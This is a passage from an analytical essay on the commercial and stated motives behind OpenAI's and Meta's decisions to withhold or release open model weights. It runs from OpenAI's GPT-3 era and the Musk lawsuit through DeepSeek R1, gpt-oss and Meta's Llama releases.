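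Altman's email may have reflected a concern for safety rather than profit, since OpenAI had long said it feared a race in which developers cut corners on safety, and fewer competitors could make such a race less likely. But his proposal fits badly with the idea that danger was still the main reason for keeping GPT-3 closed, even if it had been in 2020. By October 2022 he was willing to let anyone run a model of about that strength on a laptop, where OpenAI could neither monitor it nor switch it off.

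Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued about the motive in text messages the same year. Alex Heath published the messages in The Verge, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), from evidence unsealed that January. Sutskever wanted OpenAI's open releases to do more damage to Stability, and complained that the company was treating open source as "a side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability".

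Murati instead wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible, and she thought the company was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers who were "hungry to build things". She wrote that rushing something out within a couple of weeks because Stability was about to release a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations".

Murati and Sutskever disagreed over whether to go after one rival quickly or win over developers patiently, but Murati also expected wide adoption to reduce competition and help OpenAI keep its lead in the long term. Neither of them mentions safety or a duty to share in the lines Heath quotes. However, Heath was choosing highlights from thousands of pages, and two colleagues texting about Stability had no reason to restate everything they believed. The messages show that competition weighed heavily in these discussions,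 but they don't rule out other important considerations.

OpenAI didn't release the model Altman had described. It launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion. The company may have been too busy to release an open model. It also had a fast-growing product that a free model might have undercut, so the release, which had seemed to carry little commercial risk in October, would have looked riskier every month.

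### GPT-4 and the open admission of competition

Until it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had at least published how it built its language models. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gave test results and discussed risks, but left out the model's size, its design, the computing power used and the training data. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

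Sutskever told The Verge that week that, of the two reasons, safety was not yet as important as competition, although he expected that to change. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he replied: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said AI would eventually become so powerful that open-sourcing it made no sense. The admission was odd because he had written in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He had apparently expected the change all along, although the public had not.

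OpenAI departed most clearly from its early mission statement with GPT-4. It had said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but it was now withholding information partly to protect a commercial lead. At least some of the benefit seems to have been private, since outside investors had a claim on the profits and Microsoft's share from its first $1 billion investment alone could reach $20 billion. OpenAI's defenders can argue, with some truth, that the revenue pays for a mission meant to help everybody.

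OpenAI kept its later flagship models closed through 2024. In September of that year it introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning even from paying users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

### *Musk v. Altman* and the meaning of "open"

Musk, who by then had his own AI company, sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case, and sued again that August. He said he had given about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit and be open source.

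OpenAI argued that "open" had always meant that everyone would share the benefits of AI, and that Musk's "Yup" showed he knew it. The 2016 email supports this well for Musk, but the argument is weaker as an account of what OpenAI told the public, because its public statements had mentioned papers, code, patents and open-source technology. This reading also makes the promise nearly impossible to break, since any company with a free version of its product could claim to be open.

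OpenAI's lawyers also said that Musk's money had come with "no strings attached", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. On the open-source clause itself they were frank about competition. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom recorded the defence's closing argument that OpenAI had removed the clause publicly, and that it avoided open source so as not to speed up its competitors. (KTVU's log dates the change to 2022, but OpenAI's own filing, which attached the amended certificate, gives April 2020.)

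A jury in Oakland ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation, finding that he had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains the dispute over dates. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, the misuse of money given for a particular charitable purpose, so that claim was in time only if the three years began in August 2021 or later. For his other claim, unjust enrichment, he had two years. He said he had not grasped the full extent of the breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

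The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed along with them (Fortune, 2026).

MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) misleadingly describes this as a verdict that OpenAI "did not breach" Musk's charitable trust. As MLex notes, the jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the form, both about timing. They never decided whether Musk had attached an open-source condition to his gifts, or whether OpenAI had broken one. Gonzalez Rogers had left both issues open before the trial. When she refused earlier to block OpenAI's restructuring, she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she found a genuine dispute over whether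 Musk had set the two conditions, and left it for the trial.

The verdict implies that, years before he sued, Musk knew or should have known about the conduct he was complaining of. His 2020 remark about "the opposite of open" probably hurt his case, though the jurors gave no reasons and may have relied on other evidence.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Even if he wins, the courts will decide only what OpenAI owed to one donor. The researchers who joined expecting to publish and the developers who expected to build on the results were not parties to the case.

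## OpenAI, 2025: open weights again after DeepSeek

At the start of 2025, OpenAI was selling access to its reasoning model, o1, through ChatGPT and the API. On 20 January DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a comparable model called R1 that anyone could download. Ten weeks later OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

### What DeepSeek gave away

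In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an independent analysis from Epoch AI, supports this for benchmark scores. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, and invited people to distil the model, meaning to train other models on its outputs. It also published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1, and said that the two largest matched o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model.

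Customers who didn't want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek to run it for them. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, a million input tokens cost $15 with o1 and $0.55 with R1, and a million output tokens cost $60 with o1 and $2.19 with R1.

On 27 January investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

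Investors were worried about how cheap R1 was, and they might well have panicked over a closed model at the same price. The open weights were a separate problem for OpenAI. It could respond to a cheap closed model by cutting its own prices, but a price cut would not help customers who wanted to run a model on their own machines. R1 gave those customers a model about as good as o1, and they paid only for the hardware.

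### "The wrong side of history"

On 31 January, eleven days after the R1 release, a Reddit user asked Altman during a Q&A whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. Altman said they were discussing it and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He thought OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but said that not everyone at the company shared this view and that it was "not our current highest priority" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

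Another user asked Sam Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Altman called DeepSeek's model very good and said OpenAI would produce better ones but would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025).

Later accounts usually repeated Altman's admission without his qualifications. In *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon (2025) misdated the remark to March and wrote that Altman had "conceded" the point. Altman was giving his personal opinion about past policy, and he acknowledged that some of his colleagues disagreed. He named no model and no date, so OpenAI could have released nothing afterwards without breaking its word.

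### From March to August

On 31 March, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The same day, Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said the company planned to release "a very capable open language model in the coming months". In the statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, Lightcap gave customer demand as the reason, saying that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, control their response times, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

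Some companies wanted models they could run themselves. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, Goldman (2025) gave the examples of a financial company that won't send customer data to an outside cloud and a manufacturer that wants AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, told her that OpenAI was losing out on such work. OpenAI had no model to offer for parts of a project that had to run on the customer's own computers. An open model would help it sell its other services for the rest of the project, which makes the model a commercial complement to those services.

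Goldman's sources also described competitive motives. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, didn't think OpenAI was mainly reacting to DeepSeek. He thought it wanted back some of the influence over developers that Meta had won with Llama. Altman seemed to have Meta in mind too. He promised that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, which is the limit in the Llama licence. (ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the limit was becoming a practical matter for OpenAI.)

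In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over safety concerns, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. On 5 August, after testing how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger model, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had promised in March to make the release in "the coming months", and it kept that promise a little over four months later.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

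The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) said the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's paid reasoning models, on the main reasoning tests, and that the smaller one performed about as well as the older o3-mini. The licence is Apache 2.0, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions a separate usage policy. Unlike Meta, OpenAI does not limit the size of the companies that can use the models.

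OpenAI designed both models to be easy to run. Each is a mixture of experts, a network made up of many sub-networks, called experts, that uses only a few of them for each token. The larger model has 128 experts in each layer and uses four at a time, so it uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters per token. OpenAI also stored most of the weights at about half a byte each. At the usual two bytes, the larger model's 117 billion parameters would fill 234 gigabytes, but the compressed model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. In 2020 OpenAI had argued that few organisations could run GPT-3 even if they had it, but by 2025 that argument no longer applied to a much better model.

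OpenAI didn't release the training data, the training code or the base models. Researchers often prefer to work with base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The open models handle only text, and OpenAI directed customers who wanted images or built-in tools to its API. On 7 August, two days after releasing the open models, it launched GPT-5 as a closed model.

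The models' design revealed little to competitors. Before the launch, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had built them only from publicly known architectural components, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI said it had used its most advanced training techniques, but the weights don't reveal those techniques.

OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, but anyone who runs gpt-oss can read all of that model's reasoning. Keeping reasoning secret was much less valuable than in 2024, because anyone who ran R1 could already read its reasoning and had DeepSeek's permission to train on it.

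### Why the release cost OpenAI little

Lambert thought OpenAI was undercutting its own products on purpose. In Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, written on launch day, he called the release a "scorched earth policy on the API market". OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini. Lambert estimated that running the open model would cost at most a tenth as much, and any company selling a comparable model would now have to compete with it.

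He suggested two motives. OpenAI might have wanted to make every mid-range model nearly worthless just before GPT-5 took the top of the market. Or it might have decided that its advantage now lay in ChatGPT's audience, which was growing towards a billion people a week, rather than in its models. Few of those people would cancel a subscription to run open weights on a rented server. Both motives were guesses, but OpenAI released the weights two days before GPT-5, which fits the first one very well.

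The release rule leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI mostly risked its revenue from o4-mini and similar models, but R1's original price was already about half of o4-mini's, so customers who cared mainly about price could leave whether or not OpenAI released anything. In spring, Rao had told Goldman that OpenAI couldn't release an open model that competed with its paid ones, and would choose something big but not too big. He was right about the size but wrong about the competition, probably because he didn't expect OpenAI to have a replacement for the paid models ready in the same week.

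Gordon reported that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, had described the usual pattern at a conference that July. A company in the lead has a very valuable asset and no reason to hand it to competitors, while a company that can't compete at the frontier can use an open model to show how advanced it is. OpenAI was in both positions. It led with its closed models and kept GPT-5 closed, as a leader would, but it behaved as a follower in open-weight language models because it had released none for six years.

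### Democratic values and American infrastructure

OpenAI also made a political case in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published on launch day. It said it would offer the models to foreign governments through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping allies build AI infrastructure. It said this would support "the global buildout of AI on US-led rails" and give undecided countries, which it called swing states, an incentive "to build on democratic AI and not autocratic AI". OpenAI described AI models as a form of soft power and noted that the White House's new AI Action Plan favoured open weights.

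A more practical argument in the post is that open-weight models let some governments and companies use advanced AI even though they aren't allowed to send data abroad or use an outside cloud. Lightcap described the same customer demand in March, and it is easy to believe.

The appeal to democracy is harder to assess. An open-weight model is an odd way to spread democratic values, since an autocratic government can also download it and fine-tune it to say what the government wants. The argument is stronger if it is about dependence, because countries that start with American models will tend to buy more American technology. But much of that technology would be OpenAI's own. If a ministry tries gpt-oss for free and later pays for OpenAI's API or data centres, both the United States and OpenAI benefit, so nobody can tell from the release which interest OpenAI had in mind.

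OpenAI had also used the Chinese threat to argue against open models. Goldman reported in April that one of its earlier reasons for not releasing them was that Chinese firms would use them to improve their own. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that open models spread democratic principles and that closed ones protect America's strategic advantage. "They're definitely talking out of both sides," Rao told Goldman. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI opens only models that rivals can't learn from, and gpt-oss came close to that. But OpenAI used the same argument for both opening and closing, so it can't explain why the company opened in 2025 and not in 2023.

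Competition explains the timing better, and Altman later more or less said so. At the launch briefing, OpenAI presented the models as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted and declined to compare them with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen. Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress* reported that Altman said about two weeks later that without the release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". It also reported that DeepSeek's strategy had been a factor in the decision.

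### No successor by December 2026

If OpenAI wanted to stop the world from building on Chinese models, it needed more than one release, because Chinese companies were putting out new models every few weeks. Its later record of open releases is therefore a good test of the political argument.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two more models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to judge whether a message breaks rules that a developer has written. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds names, bank account numbers and other personal data in text, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It only labels text and can't write any, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*. All three models are under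 the Apache 2.0 license, and none is a new general-purpose language model.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released an open-weight successor to gpt-oss by early December 2026. Its release list from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6 and a family of GPT-6 models, which it offers through ChatGPT and the API, but no such successor. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum, a user set out a detailed specification for a 48-billion-parameter replacement. In August 2026, OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to report results for its new Jalapeño chip.

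The outcome that Altman had warned about largely happened, at least among developers who choose between many companies' models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to such models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures exclude ChatGPT's traffic and models that people run themselves. In October, Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one if Meta and the start-up Reflection had not just announced theirs. By that measure, OpenAI had let gpt-oss fall far behind.

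So far, gpt-oss looks like a one-off response. The specialised releases continue what OpenAI had done with CLIP and Whisper, when it gave away models that earned it little. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because in August 2025 it never said it would release a second general open-weight model. It may yet do so, since sixteen months is short compared with the six years between GPT-2 and gpt-oss.

The strategic explanation predicts the 2025 release more clearly than it predicts this silence. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and a rival's release of that kind is supposed to leave a company with less to lose by opening its own models. OpenAI may have kept its flagship closed because it was still ahead of the open models and could charge for that lead, since the four highest-scoring models on the index Mozilla used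 in September were all closed. But that doesn't explain why it released no new mid-sized model, unless OpenAI thought it had little left to gain from one when there were so many free alternatives. Concern about danger could also explain the silence, because models had become much better at hacking by then.

OpenAI continued to speak favorably of open weights. It signed the July 2026 letter supporting them, and Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini suspected that OpenAI mostly feared the government deciding which models companies may offer. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers that same month about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman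 as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". Signing a letter doesn't reduce a company's sales, so it is much weaker evidence of conviction than a second release would have been.

### Whether Altman simply changed his mind

OpenAI's defenders can reply that people should change their minds when the evidence changes, and that doing so is not insincere. The evidence had changed, because once R1 was public, withholding a model of that class no longer prevented anyone from getting the capability. Lambert also argued that the fears OpenAI's leaders voiced about open models in 2023 had proved overblown, and that Meta and the Chinese companies had shown this by releasing theirs first. Models had also become small enough for customers to run.

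Altman's wording also counts in his favour. He volunteered that his colleagues disagreed and that the matter wasn't urgent, which an executive who only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to do.

But most of this evidence was older than R1. Meta had been releasing strong models since 2023, so there had already been two years to see whether open weights caused disasters. The change in January 2025 was that an open model had caught up with OpenAI's own. That mainly concerns competition, although it bears on safety too. Altman had also considered an open release in the 2022 email about getting ahead of Stability, so he was open to the idea before R1.

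Sam Altman may have been sincere when he said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open weights, even if the company released them only when it had a competitive reason to. If his new view had become company policy, OpenAI should have released more general-purpose open-weight models after the pressure of early 2025 passed, but so far it has not.

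## Meta, 2023 to early 2025: the case for open weights

By the time OpenAI tried to win developers back in 2025, many had been building on Meta's Llama models for two years. Meta released Llama weights four times between February 2023 and July 2024. Zuckerberg explained why at unusual length in a public letter, interviews and calls with investors. He gave reasons of principle and self-interest, and said when Meta might stop releasing weights.

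### From a research model to a rival of GPT-4

Meta introduced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and banned commercial use. Meta's researchers reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests, though GPT-3 was more than ten times as large.

About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. The programmer Georgi Gerganov soon wrote software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest into a passable imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Meta hadn't chosen any of this, so the leak isn't evidence of what it believed about openness. But Meta learned from it how much work outsiders would do on a model they could download.

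In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 free for commercial use by all but the largest companies. Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook at the time that "it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

In April 2024 Meta published Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In July it published its flagship, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the biggest Llama 2.

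The table compares each release with OpenAI's best model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The companies ran the tests themselves and in slightly different ways, so a gap of a point or two means little.

| Release | Score of the largest model released (%) | OpenAI's best model at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 63 | GPT-3.5: 70 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 69 | GPT-4: 86 |
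| Llama 3, April 2024 | 82 | GPT-4 Turbo: about 86 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 89 | GPT-4o: 89 |

Llama 2 was better than its predecessor but further behind OpenAI's best model, because GPT-4 had come out in between. By July 2024 Meta had closed the gap on this exam, and Fortune judged that Llama had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy. But in December 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta's Llama AI, but also uses rival GPT-4* (Hays, 2024) reported that Meta's internal coding tool used GPT-4 alongside Llama.

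Doubters argued that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). The release dates fit that explanation, since Meta was behind when it released the first three sets of weights and roughly level when it released the fourth. It had therefore never had to decide whether to give away a lead.

### The July 2024 letter

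Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared AI to Unix, an operating system that big computer companies once sold in their own closed versions. Linux, a free alternative, started behind but came to run most of the world's servers. He expected open models to overtake closed ones in the same way, and he wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI.

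Zuckerberg began with the benefits to developers, including some that OpenAI's Brad Lightcap would also list eight months later, such as fine-tuning and keeping data private. He also wrote that developers could distil Llama 3.1 into smaller models, that no supplier could change the model they relied on or cut off their access, and that running it would cost about half as much as GPT-4o. The saving was uncertain, because the flagship model needed a server with about eight top-end chips, and a developer had to keep that server busy to save money.

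Zuckerberg's case that open weights would benefit Meta began with Apple. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, and Apple decides what apps on them may do. He told Patel that he resented Apple's fees but was more upset when Apple refused to let Meta launch a feature. He didn't want a few AI companies to have the same power over Meta's products.

That is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, and Zuckerberg gave separate reasons in the letter for publishing it. If only Meta used Llama, he wrote, nobody else would develop the tools, chips and efficiency improvements that come with an industry standard. He thought competition was so close that releasing any one model would give rivals little advantage. He also pointed out that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so a free Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's.

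The comparison with Linux is weaker than it seems, because Linux's maintainers can add good changes from outside programmers to the next version, but nobody can merge thousands of fine-tuned Llamas into the next Llama. Meta mostly gains from the software outsiders write around the model, such as programs that run it faster. Outsiders can write much of that software for any published model of a similar design, so Meta doesn't need to release its flagship to get it.

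In the last part of the letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models were good for the world. They would spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power. He also argued that they would be safer:

- **Accidental harm.** More people can examine an open model, so they should find more of its faults.
- **Misuse by individuals.** Models learn mostly from the internet, so the right comparison is with what a person could already find through a search engine. Governments and large companies can run the same models on far more computers and so keep individuals in check.
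- **Hostile states.** Spies can steal weights that fit on a portable drive. If America closed its models, its adversaries would get them anyway, while start-ups and universities would go without.

Patel had already pressed Zuckerberg on misuse in April, pointing out that people can fine-tune the safeguards away. Zuckerberg agreed that some would. He argued that a hacker with a weak AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger AI, which is plausible for software. Patel then asked what would happen if bioweapons didn't work that way, and Zuckerberg conceded that he wasn't sure everything did. A defender with more computers may still be unable to make and distribute a vaccine before a disease spreads.

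Spies can steal the weights of a closed model, so closing it is imperfect protection. But it still limits who can get the weights, because far fewer groups can steal them from a large technology company than can download them from a public link.

Only this last part of the letter rests on principle, that is, on reasons that would hold whatever Meta sold. If it is dangerous for one company to have much stronger AI than everyone else, that applies to Meta too, so the argument for releasing Llama would get stronger if Meta took the lead. The rest of the letter is about what developers and Meta would gain. Zuckerberg was open about Meta's gain, so critics who accuse him of passing off a business strategy as charity are being unfair.

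### What Meta expected to earn

Zuckerberg told investors on a February 2024 call that Meta's long-standing strategy was to open its general infrastructure, in which he included Llama, and keep its products proprietary (Meta, 2024). Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI* quotes him saying on the same call that "there will be other open-source models available anyway" and that openness did little to make Meta's products less distinctive. The first benefit he listed, VentureBeat reported, was that outsiders' work made the software safer and cheaper to run.

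Zuckerberg's favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, manufacturers made the parts in larger volumes, and prices fell. He told Patel that this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so if outsiders found ways to run models 10 percent more efficiently, the company could save $10 billion.

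That saving is a rough estimate of G in the release rule, the gain from publishing a model. It is probably too high for any single release, because the saving would depend on years of outside work on many models. But even a small fraction of it would have covered the cost of training Llama 3.1, and Meta had very little model revenue to lose.

Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that the largest companies, especially those with public clouds, would have to "come and make a business arrangement with us" before using Llama 2, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*. In April 2024, he told Patel that Meta had deals with basically all the major cloud companies. He thought Meta should get a share of the revenue when they resold its model, but he didn't know how significant the money would be.

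In March 2025 a newly unredacted court filing confirmed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with companies that hosted Llama, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. These agreements are in tension with the letter's statement about not selling access. But Zuckerberg had announced the arrangement twenty months earlier, so the filing is poor evidence that he was hiding it. The agreements also gave Meta a reason to want other companies to host Llama.

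Meta expected far more revenue from generative AI as a whole. It estimated $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta had put the 2025 figure at more than $2 billion by June 2024, a month before the letter, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025).

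Two billion dollars was about four days' revenue for Meta, which took in $48.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, but the ten-year forecast was enormous. It shows that Meta expected AI to become a very large business when Zuckerberg wrote the letter. It doesn't show that Meta was secretly planning to sell Llama, because "generative AI revenue" could include advertising and assistants as well as access to models. But if much of that money came to depend on people paying for the model itself, Zuckerberg could no longer say that releasing it cost Meta nothing.

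### "Needs to be GPT4"

These figures became public through *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which thirteen authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated copies of their books. (The judge ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025, mainly because the authors had made the wrong arguments.) The authors' lawyers wanted to show that Llama was a commercial product, since that would weaken Meta's defence. In *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment (2025)*, they called Llama part of "a calculated bet to generate potentially massive profits" and quoted Meta's statement that it hoped one day to recoup its investment.

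The court also unsealed internal messages. In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, emailed the Llama researcher Hugo Touvron that the company's goal "needs to be GPT4". He added that Meta had "to learn how to build frontier and win this race", as quoted in *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI*.

In an email quoted by Windows Central, Sony Theakanath, a director of product at Meta, called LibGen, a large library of pirated books, "essential to meet SOTA numbers", meaning scores that matched the best models. Theakanath had heard by word of mouth that OpenAI and Mistral used it too. According to the email, Meta's generative AI group had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 under certain conditions, including that it not disclose the use.

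The messages show that Meta's managers badly wanted to catch OpenAI. They don't show why Meta released its model weights, because a company that sincerely wanted the best model in the world to be open would also have needed to match GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever's 2022 texts about Stability are much stronger evidence of motive, since he was discussing open releases as a way to hurt a competitor. Theakanath's email shows a limit to Meta's openness. The company published weights that anyone could use while planning not to disclose some of the books used to train them.

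### When Meta would stop

Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2024 that he was strongly inclined to release models, but added, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta wouldn't release a model with a qualitatively new capability if it felt that doing so would be irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg found it hard to give one in the abstract and said the question was which harms Meta would be unable to mitigate.

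Patel said he wished Meta would write down its limits in advance, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about the most extreme risks, but said Meta was focusing on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework about ten months later.

Zuckerberg also had commercial reservations. Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion if it were totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He noted that Meta had never published the code for Instagram, because Instagram is a product. If the model became "more of the product", he said, releasing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", since Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He didn't think Meta had reached that point.

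Zuckerberg's answer is close to the release rule. He was willing to publish models while Meta gained more than it lost, and he could already see how the losses might grow. If Meta later closed a flagship model to sell access to it, or because releasing it no longer helped, it would be doing what he had said it might do. His answer is also strong evidence against the conviction explanation, because although he appeared to believe in openness, he never offered to sacrifice much for it.

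The interview doesn't fully excuse a later change, though. The condition "as long as it's helping us" is so loose that Meta deserves little credit for sticking to it. In the same interview, Zuckerberg also complained that investors didn't understand why Meta would open its models and assumed the openness was temporary. He compared them to Romans before the emperor Augustus, who could imagine peace only as a short rest before the next attack, and he clearly meant that the investors were wrong.

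The letter also left out most of these reservations. Zuckerberg described how Meta tested models before release, but he named no circumstances in which it would stop releasing them. He predicted that Llama would lead the industry from the following year, and he urged developers to build on it for the long term. A start-up that chose Llama after reading the letter could reasonably expect the next flagship to be open, although he had not promised to release any particular model. He had thought through the exceptions three months earlier and should have explained them to the developers he was urging to use Llama.

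DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 then weakened Zuckerberg's business case. He had argued that other open models would exist anyway, so Meta might as well lead, but now the Chinese start-up led instead. Nine days after the release, he told investors it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" about what R1 meant for Meta (Fortune, 2025). Meta now had even less to lose by releasing a comparable Llama, but also less to gain, since it could use R1 in its own products without publishing anything.

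## Meta, April 2025 to April 2026: the best model withheld

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, eleven weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Zuckerberg had predicted that Llama would lead the industry that year, but critics widely panned Llama 4 as a dud (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Unlike R1 and o1, the new models answered without first reasoning step by step.

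Meta made things worse by advertising Llama 4 with scores from unreleased versions that it had fine-tuned for particular tasks. The model that people could download scored lower. Meta later admitted this but denied a more serious charge, that it had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. One of its AI executives wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Open weights gave Meta little room to exaggerate, because anyone who doubted the scores could download the model and rerun the tests.

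Meta had also planned to release a more powerful Llama 4 model, Behemoth. According to Mezha, Meta finished training it but kept postponing the release because engineers doubted it was enough of an improvement on earlier versions. The delay is weak evidence of Meta's views on openness, since a company that sold closed models would also have held back a disappointing one.

### New leaders and talk of a closed model

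In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a start-up that labels the data that companies use to train AI. The deal brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta as its first chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams under Wang in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. (Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at virtually everything.) In an internal memo quoted by Goldman (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Zuckerberg said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way" and named eleven researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which keep their best models closed.

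Within weeks, Wang and a few other leaders of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* excerpts the New York Times report on the talks, which cites two people with knowledge of them. CNBC reported the same month that the new leaders had questioned the open strategy and favoured a more powerful proprietary model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's "position on open source AI is unchanged".

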